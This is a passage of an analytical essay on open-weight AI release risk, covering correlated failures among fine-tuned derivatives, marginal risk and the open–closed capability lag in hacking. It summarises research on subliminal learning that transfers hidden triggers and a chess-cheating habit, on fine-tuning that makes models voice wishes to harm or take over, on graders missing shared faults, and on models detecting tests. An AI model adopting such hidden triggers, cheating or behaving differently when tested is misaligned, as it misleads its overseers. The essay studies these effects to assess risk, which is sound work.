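Engineers who design backup equipment also have to allow for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several units. Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if the generators are in the same basement and half of each one's failures come from floods that stop both, they fail together about one time in 200.

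A hospital with two generators is in trouble only if both fail. With critical attempts, one failure may be enough for a catastrophe, and then a common cause of failure makes a catastrophe less likely. If each generator has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 2 per cent if they fail independently, but about 1.5 per cent if half of each generator's failures are shared with the other.

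The same reasoning applies to derivatives. Let *f* be the chance that the base model has a flaw that makes every derivative fail, and *r* the chance that a derivative fails for a reason of its own. The chance of at least one failure among *n* derivatives is then

*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ)

The term (1 − *r*)ⁿ is the chance that no derivative fails for its own reasons, so 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ is the chance that at least one does. Multiplying by (1 − *f*) counts those failures only when the shared flaw is absent, because every derivative fails when it is present.

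In the table, *f* is 1 per cent. All the values are invented.

| Number of derivatives | Shared flaw, *r* = 0.01% | Shared flaw, *r* = 0.0001% | Fully independent, about 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% | 1.00% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.01% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10.4% | 1.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.6% | 2.0% | over 99.9% |

A single derivative is about equally dangerous in all three columns. Going from one derivative to a thousand multiplies the risk by about ten in the first column, by 1.1 in the second and by nearly a hundred in the third. Multiplying one derivative's risk by the number of derivatives therefore overstates the total risk in all three columns, and does so badly if most of the risk is shared.

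But the number of derivatives matters even when most of the risk is shared. In the first column, the shared flaw accounts for 99 per cent of each derivative's risk, yet a thousand derivatives are ten times as dangerous as one. Separate failures add about as much risk as the shared flaw once the number of derivatives reaches *f* divided by *r*, which is 100 in the first column and 10,000 in the second.

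### Fewer failures, but larger ones

On average, about ten of the thousand derivatives fail, whether or not the risk is shared. If they fail independently, the number of failures is almost always close to ten and practically never reaches 50. If they share a flaw, usually none or very few fail, but one time in a hundred they all do.

Which of these is worse depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, independent failures are far more dangerous. If people lose control only when 50 agents seek power at once, as in the earlier example based on Carlsmith's correlated cases, the thousand agents pose almost no risk if they fail independently, while the shared flaw leaves a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Premise 5 is therefore the wrong test for catastrophes that require many systems to fail together.

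A shared flaw also doesn't have to make every system fail. Suppose the clinic's base model misreads the name of a drug that vets give only to parrots. Every clinic that uses a derivative has the flaw, but only those that treat parrots will notice it.

If there is a 1 per cent chance that a base model has a dangerous flaw, and one system in a thousand meets the situation that triggers it, a single system has a 0.001 per cent chance of failing. With a thousand systems, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.63 per cent. Adding systems can therefore greatly increase the chance of a failure even if they are identical copies, but never above the 1 per cent chance that the flaw exists.

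### How alike relatives are

Nobody knows *f* or *r* for an irrecoverable catastrophe. The available evidence is about how similar related models are and how often modifying a model introduces new faults.

Laufer and colleagues compared models' labels and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent had, on average, labels more similar to each other's than to their parent's. Random changes would have the opposite effect, because each model would depart from the parent in its own direction. The result suggests that people who work separately often make similar changes, perhaps because they use the same tools and want similar products. Their models might therefore also share faults introduced by fine-tuning, although similar labels are weak evidence of similar behaviour.

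The method that Li and colleagues use to tell parent models from their children depends on two siblings' weights having changed in clearly different directions, and it usually gives the right answer. This suggests that siblings' weights do change differently, but it doesn't establish that the siblings behave differently, since different changes to the weights can have the same effect on a model's answers.

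### Being wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The study used answers from 349 models to about 12,000 questions and from another 71 models to about 14,000.

When both models in a pair from the larger group were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at random. For one pair of Llama models, one apparently built on the other, the figure was 97 per cent.

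Shared ancestry explains only part of this. In the larger group, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture, or basic design, raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their designs and companies differed. Using several base models instead of one would therefore make errors less correlated, but still far from independent.

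Two papers also found shared errors among models from different developers. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each model had independently missed half the questions, there would almost certainly have been no question that all 37 missed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together.

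Some of this agreement would arise even between unrelated models. A multiple-choice question may have a particularly tempting wrong option or a mistake in its answer key, and any two sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something surprising happens. These studies are good evidence that errors are not independent, but none of them measured dangerous behaviour, and they don't provide an estimate of *f*.

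Correlated errors also matter when people use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that they gave less accurate models too much credit, especially those from the grader's own company or model family. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. If a clinic monitors its booking agent with another derivative of the same base model, the monitor may overlook the faults the two share.

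### Traits that pass between relatives

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then say cats far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

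In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) investigated which similarities between teacher and student matter. They repeated the experiment thousands of times with small models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million weights. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher that had no favourite animal.

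| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| They started training from the same weights but saw the data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| They had the same design, but different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| They had different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

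The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. The effect can therefore occur without a common base, but a common base makes it much stronger and more reliable.

The preference passes to the student partly because a teacher with a favourite animal uses some numbers more often than it otherwise would. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why students that share the teacher's base model are more susceptible. The instruction to love an animal changes the teacher's internal activity, which also affects its numbers, and part of this connection is specific to the model. A student with the same base can best reproduce the numbers by changing in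 the same way, so it acquires the preference too.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that students can also pick up traits more worrying than a fondness for cats. In one experiment, the teacher, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, had a strong tendency to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. After training on the teacher's number lists, students with the same base tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent before. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did the same for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. Tests that didn't include a woman's name would have missed this habit.

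In both experiments, the students learned from the words or numbers the teacher chose and from the probabilities it gave to the 32 most likely options for each one. Many closed services don't reveal this many probabilities, but anyone with a model's weights can calculate them. Dubiński and colleagues also improved students' letter counting by training them only on the teacher's ordinary answers to unrelated questions, so the probabilities aren't always necessary.

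Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter. It also usually faded when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher to have a preference clearly affected the students in only one of four models.

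*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that adapters are essential. It reports that full fine-tuning also passes on the trait, but only with much more data. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student model named cats 3 per cent of the time if all its weights could change and 87 per cent of the time with the smallest kind of adapter. Even if the effect were limited to adapters, it would still be a concern, because adapters are a popular way to fine-tune large models.

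Subliminal learning matters for premise 5 because a fault that starts in one derivative can spread to others that don't descend from it. If the second clinic trains its model on text written by the first clinic's model, the second model may acquire a fault that was in neither the base model nor the second clinic's own letters. The two models then share a failure that began in only one of them. This happens most easily between models with the same base. The experiments don't show how often it happens outside laboratories.

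### New faults from narrow training

Other experiments show that modifying a model can give it dangerous tendencies that its base did not show. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes gave answers expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

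Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the security holes from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another AI model scored the completions. When the opening was about being betrayed by somebody trusted, a version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about taking a gun and looking for the person.

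GPT-4o again became misaligned. The researchers trained each model twice with different random settings, and only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and a Qwen model (235 billion), became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so only once. This suggests that chance in training affects the outcome, although results just above and just below the threshold for significance may differ little.

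Training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models. This is less surprising, because the test included questions about safety and harm. The result also shows that derivatives of different base models can fail together if people train them on the same bad data. For example, if an online collection of vets' letters contains a lot of careless advice, every clinic that fine-tunes a model on it could get a worse model, whichever base it used.

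Larger models were more susceptible in both experiments. The correlation between size and the amount of misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. If this pattern continues, *r* would be highest for derivatives of the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be critical attempts. But only a few of the models had more than 200 billion weights, and most of the correlation for insecure code comes from those few.

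Stopping training earlier can also reduce the danger. In five of the seven runs where insecure code produced misalignment, this avoided the misalignment while the model kept at least 90 per cent of the skill it was learning. It never worked for the medical advice. It also requires someone to test the model's general behaviour during training, which the clinic's technician would have no obvious reason to do.

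Fine-tuning seems to bring out some tendencies already in the base model and to add others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion weights on several kinds of bad advice. For each question, they compared how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were with how harmful the original model's answers were before its safety training. The average correlation was only about 0.3, and models trained on different data went wrong on different questions.

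Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser extent. Material that looks respectable can therefore also create new faults.

It is hard to predict when fine-tuning will make a model misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice and then on good advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and to resist being misaligned again. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick recovery mostly disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. If something as superficial as answer length matters this much, someone fine-tuning a model can't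 easily tell whether a new dataset is safe.

All these studies measured what models write in answer to short prompts. A model may write that it wants to rule the world without having a consistent plan to do so. So the results are good evidence that modification can create new bad tendencies, but weaker evidence that it can create persistent goals that would lead to loss of control.

### Which modifications add a new chance of failure

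The evidence supports a rough classification. The entries for merges and scaffolds rest on reasoning, since none of these experiments tested them.

| Modification | Effect on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Copying a model or changing its file format | Repeats the chance the model already had |
| Compressing it | Repeats it almost entirely |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary material | Mostly repeats it, but adds a small new chance |
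| Fine-tuning on harmful or careless material | Can add a large new chance, which others share if they use the same material |
| Training on a relative's output | Can repeat the relative's own faults |
| Merging models | Can pass on faults from any of the parents |
| Adding a scaffold or new permissions | Adds a new chance without changing the weights, which others share if they use the same scaffold |

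The number of separate chances therefore depends on how many different changes people make, not on how many models they publish. In the Granite family, for example, most of the fine-tunes descend from two others, and a fault in one of those two could affect its whole branch without affecting the rest of the family. That branch would then have its own *f* in the formula.

Misuse is different, because the catastrophe happens if somebody's plan works. Three groups that use one model to plan attacks have different laboratories, skills and luck, so their chances of success are partly independent. But they share the model's mistakes. If it is wrong about a crucial step in making a pathogen, all three may get that step wrong, which would protect everyone else.

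For loss of control, most derivatives probably share the base model's risk of failure and add little of their own. Premise 5 is therefore false if it means each derivative adds a full, independent risk. A weaker version is probably true, because some modifications create new faults, and with thousands of derivatives even a small *r* can matter more than *f*.

### Outsiders who look for the shared flaw

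Open release can also reduce the risk from a shared flaw, because people outside the company can look for it. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can check a developer's claims, and that some research on how models work internally requires the weights. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein could save a version of the open models every few training steps and see when misalignment appeared. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such versions for GPT-4o, so they could only try training that model more gently.

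Having many investigators helps for the same reason that having many derivatives is dangerous. If 100 teams search independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 87 per cent. But if they all run the same standard tests, they may all miss it, which would be a common-cause failure of the search. Tse and colleagues add that finding flaws helps only if people have the skill and coordination to act on them. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers exploit it.

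After a developer publishes a fix for a shared flaw, some installed copies will keep the old weights. Suppose 900 of a thousand users install the fix. If the flaw makes every system fail sooner or later, the remaining 100 will still fail, so the fix makes the disaster smaller but no less likely. If each system instead has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ever triggering the flaw, the fix cuts the chance that at least one does from about 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Finding a shared flaw is therefore most useful if the flaw is rarely triggered or if a catastrophe would require many systems to fail at once.

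## What a release adds to what was already possible

Under premise 6, a critical attempt counts against a release only if it would not have happened without the release. The number a release adds is the expected number of critical attempts with the release minus the expected number without it. People have to estimate the second number from what else an attacker could have used.

### Closed models, older open models and web searches

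Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technologies, such as web search. A developer can also compare a new model with the open models already available. These comparisons can give quite different results.

Suppose a gang wants to break into a hospital's network. Its chance of success is 2 per cent with web searches and ordinary software, 5 per cent with the best existing open model, 6 per cent with a closed model that it has to trick, and 7 per cent with a new open model. The release adds 5, 2 or 1 percentage points, depending on which alternative the new model is compared with. Without the release, the gang would use its best alternative, the closed model, so the release seems to add 1 point if the gang can keep using that model. If there is an even chance that the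 closed model's developer bans the gang, which then falls back on the older open model, the gang's chance of success without the release is 5.5 per cent, and the release adds 1.5 points.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend for such an analysis. In the case of the fraudster who uses the clinic's derivative to write false invoices, an investigator would first describe the threat precisely. She would then find out how common invoice fraud already is and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, stop it. Next she would look for evidence that the model makes the fraud more frequent or more convincing than a copied template would. Finally, she would assess how hard it is to defend against any increase, and state her assumptions and what she doesn't know.

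Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, and models have since improved a great deal. Their definition of marginal risk covers only intentional misuse, so the survey does not help assess the risk of loss of control.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

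OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained the larger gpt-oss model as a capable attacker might. The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It made one version that refused almost nothing, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

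They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking a closed service. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

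In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on that task. It was worse than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

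This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it anticipates what downstream actors might do, but it has biases in both directions. The researchers didn't retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, so those models' worst cases are probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss probably adds less than it seems to. But treating o3 without refusals as the alternative assumes that an attacker can get past all of a closed service's refusals without ever being banned. If that is difficult, gpt-oss adds more than the comparison with o3 suggests.

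SecureBio's tests also left out two alternatives, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because both appeared after it had finished its analysis. Wallace and colleagues didn't try to maximise the model's ability to improve AI systems, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from the High level there. Their results therefore provide little evidence about loss of control.

### Small additions that accumulate

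OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models available at the time. The next developer can include gpt-oss in its comparison, and the developer after that can include both gpt-oss and the next developer's model. Each may correctly find that its own model adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that such small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. If each release raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, 20 releases multiply it by about 2.7.

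The general ability of open models has followed a similar pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The table shows a few open models, each of which scored higher than the one before.

| Open model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
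| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The score ranges of neighbouring models overlap so much that each developer could have called its model about as capable as the one before, but those of the first and last models don't overlap. These scores measure general ability, and danger may not rise at the same rate. A more capable model that is still below the critical level may add no critical attempts, and defences may improve faster than models do.

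A developer could avoid the problem by always comparing its model with the open models available on a fixed date, such as May 2025. But it would then be held responsible for everything other developers had released since, which would remain available even if it kept its own model closed.

Rival releases cause a similar problem. Suppose two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can correctly say that its own release adds almost nothing, because the other model is coming anyway, yet together the two releases add the whole danger. A company can use marginal risk to judge what its own decision changes, but a government that could restrain both companies should look at the combined effect.

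### How far open models trail

The comparison with closed models depends on the frontier lag, which is how long the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the lag was six months.

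Epoch gives two reasons the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the index can't include them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. One part of the evaluation gave each model five tries at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

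The other part used simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the most out of them. It also warns against applying the figures to anything except hacking.

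*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch, gives a newer but similar estimate. It uses an index of hacking ability and finds that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to October 2026. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the lag has not necessarily grown since July. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months in a study of models up to February 2026.

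An average can also hide large differences between tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models at finding known weaknesses in software but trailed both at developing ways to exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the weaknesses a security company had planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models in the test. But The Decoder reports that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on attacks and could not complete the hardest levels in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

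The gap between restricted and open models seems to widen on harder tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a November 2026 test by the company Vals in two simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the goals and an open DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's 21. Causing an irrecoverable catastrophe would presumably be harder still, so open models that lag by a few months on ordinary tasks could lag by longer on the abilities needed to cause one.

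The open model's lower cost makes the difference smaller in practice. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's open model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's closed one. An attacker could make at least five attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

### What the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers have an open model of the same ability. Developers of closed models help by giving selected defenders access first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, announces a model for finding and fixing weaknesses. The company offers it to chosen security customers before expanding access.

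Some evidence suggests that the head start helps. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to 13 large American firms. Mediafax reproduces a summary of research that compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which were not allowed to use it. By that comparison, the 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than they would have without the model. When the comparison was with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so some of the gain may come from the kind of firm it picked. Finding flaws also doesn't guarantee that users install the fixes.

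A head start can also fail because a security fix reveals the flaw it repairs, so an attacker doesn't need to match the model that found the flaw. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users by studying fixes that were already public but had not yet reached those users. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once a fix is public, defenders have to rely on delivering it quickly, even with a frontier lag of six months.

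The same lag of a few months helps defenders less against a biological attack. People can't download an update against a new pathogen, and countries may need years to stock protective equipment or pass laws on screening DNA orders. For loss of control, the lag matters most if the leading closed models are aligned and can help prepare defences, as Alexander hopes.

### Attempts that would have come anyway

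If one developer publishes a dangerous model three months before a rival would have published an equally dangerous one, the effect on the number of critical attempts depends on how attackers behave.

If criminal gangs make four critical attempts a year for as long as they have a suitable model, releasing one three months earlier adds one attempt. But if a single group plans exactly one attack and is only waiting for a model that can help, the earlier release adds no attempts and just makes the planned one happen three months sooner. That can still increase the risk, because defences may improve in the meantime. If they would have cut the chance of success from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, the earlier release adds 0.4 percentage points of risk.

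If no rival would ever have published a comparable model, the release adds every attempt people make with it, except those they would have made by other means. A release therefore adds the most attempts when the model is well ahead of other open models and nobody is about to catch up. Publishing a slightly better version of a model that is already available adds few.

It is hard to check the claim that a rival would have released a similar model anyway. The rival may publish partly because the first developer did, or may build its model faster by studying the first one. In that case, the first release helped to cause the second, so the first developer can't use the second as an excuse. The frontier lag measures how long open developers have taken to match closed models in the past, so it can't show how long they would have taken if the leading open developer had held back.

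### What people have done with open models

In the most extensive recent case, reported by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, a hacking group linked to China called Vapor Panda directed AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The agents ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company estimates the attackers broke into about 140 of the targets, but has confirmed what they did once inside at only nine. The agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas a human hacker typically manages up to 40.

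The attack shows how much AI can increase the number of attempts a small team makes. The contribution of the open weights is less clear. Neither The Vanguard USA nor National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports whether the group ran the model on its own computers. If it used a hosted service, the host could have cut the group off, and a closed model with equally weak safeguards might have worked just as well.

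The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that hackers linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI. They liked DeepSeek's models because they were cheap, adaptable and had weak safeguards. Researchers had not recorded any attack with the more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Western closed models were in demand but took more effort to trick, and some Chinese hackers used ChatGPT and Claude Code anyway. Closed models are therefore a real but less convenient alternative for these groups. A measure of the frontier lag doesn't capture this difference because it compares the models' capabilities, not their price or how easily they can be tricked.

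Axios also reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, and Lambert (2026) described it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But defenders using closed models also find and disclose flaws, so the size of the wave doesn't measure the effect of open weights.

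People have used open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent and illegal images of children, and open release has probably made a clearer difference to these harms. A hosted service can refuse such requests and report the user, but nobody can do that when someone runs the model at home. The harm to victims is severe, but it is not the kind of irrecoverable catastrophe that makes an attempt critical.

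By contrast, the most serious incidents of AI acting on its own that became public in summer 2026 involved closed models that their own developers controlled.

*Beyond the Binary* notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is right about future models. But the record is some evidence about past releases, because people have had years to misuse those models and have caused serious harm without causing a catastrophe.

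### What AI access added in a laboratory

The gpt-oss tests measured the information models contain, but making a weapon also requires success in a laboratory. In February 2026, researchers reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Some could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet.

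About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps, so the models may have helped a little. Because so few people in either group finished the series, the trial could not rule out a larger benefit.

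The trial compared people with AI to people without it, so it doesn't show how open models differ from closed ones. It still suggests a limit, because if access to AI of any kind adds little for novices, publishing the weights of a similar model can't add much for them either. The trial also suggests that high scores on written biology questions, like those the retrained gpt-oss got on some tests, don't translate directly into success in the laboratory.

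Both conclusions apply to novices and to models from mid-2025. A skilled team could benefit more, and later models may give novices better practical help, for example by using photographs of their work to spot mistakes.

### Whether openness helps defenders as much

Supporters of open release argue that defenders can use the same models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach of its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, arguing that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a gang can.

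Open models are most useful to defenders who can't get the best closed ones. A vet's clinic won't be among the first firms to receive a restricted model, as a large bank may be, but it could pay a technician a few dollars to run an open model against its booking system and find the worst weaknesses. An open model also lets a company examine its systems without sending their details to somebody else's servers. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, says in Mediafax that cheap models also help companies that want to test and protect themselves.

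Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from access to the same open model. An attacker can look for one weakness in any of a thousand clinics, while each clinic has to keep finding and repairing its own weaknesses without breaking its system. Suppose the model helps 90 per cent of the clinics to repair every serious weakness. An attacker who needs only one victim still has 100 possible targets, whereas a gang that wants to rob as many clinics as possible has lost most of its targets. Openness therefore protects better against widespread ordinary crime than against an attack that needs only one way in.

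In biology, sharing a model helps defenders even less. A scientist can use it to develop a vaccine or a test, but the result can't protect anyone until it has been through trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing, and an attacker faces none of these delays.

### Whether closed models offer the same opportunities

Releasing a model's weights adds little risk if people can misuse closed models just as easily. Attackers can trick closed models into helping them, retrain some of them, or steal their weights, and each of these options reduces the marginal risk of open release. But all of them are worse for an attacker than downloading the weights, at least when the closed model has strong safeguards.

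Others can also copy part of a closed model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In April 2026, a White House office accused groups based in China of covertly copying American models on an industrial scale, according to the HuffPost Greece article *CrowdStrike*. The article also covers a report by CrowdStrike, which China's embassy in Washington rejected as slander under the pretext of cybersecurity.

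Distillation seems to have limits. The Decoder raises it as a possible explanation for why Kimi K3 trails by so much on the hardest attacks, which would fit if answers to ordinary questions pass on ordinary skills more readily than exceptional ones. Even so, distillation weakens the contrast between open and closed release, because someone can use a powerful closed model's answers to build an open one. Publishing the original weights could still do harm, since it would give everyone the full ability at once, including whatever distillation fails to copy.

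### Cyberattacks, biology and loss of control

Premise 6 is partly true for cyberattacks. Open models give attackers cheap tools that developers can't take back, and some attacks would probably not have happened without them. But many attackers could have used a closed model with more effort or waited a few months for the next open one. A typical release therefore mostly makes attacks happen sooner and makes them cheaper. A release that suddenly matched the best closed models on the hardest tasks would add much more, because defenders would lose the months they now use to prepare.

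In biology, the evidence suggests that open models from mid-2025 added little to what was already possible. That evidence comes from one developer's tests and a trial with novices, so it can't be extended to much more capable models or to skilled groups. The first open model to supply what a determined group lacks would matter far more than the tenth. An extra year before that release would be more valuable than an extra year before a comparable release in hacking, because biological defences take so long to build.

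Nobody has measured how much a release adds to the risk of loss of control. The best closed models will probably reach the critical level first, so their developers are likely to make the first critical attempts whether or not anyone publishes weights. If one of those attempts ends in catastrophe, later releases will no longer matter. If they all go well, open release could add attempts by people no developer supervises, and premise 6 would be true of any of those attempts that would not have happened otherwise.

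## How release decisions are made when there is no recall

When OpenAI found that its GPT-4o update flattered users, it restored the old version within days. A developer that publishes weights can't do that. It has to judge the model before most users have tried it, and take any precautions that require control of the weights before releasing them.

Tse and colleagues recommend making some of these decisions before training. Because the safety gap tends to widen with model size, they want developers to estimate it before choosing how large to make the model. They also recommend new tests whenever the mode of release changes. A developer that has offered a model as a closed service for six months shouldn't rely on its old results when deciding whether to publish the weights.

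### Testing the worst version

Standard tests put questions to a model and score the answers. Tse and colleagues point out that this measures only the minimum harm a model could do, since anyone with the weights can modify it to do more. They want developers to attack their own models by retraining them and editing their weights, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to give outside auditors full access to the weights. Even these tests can mislead, because leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

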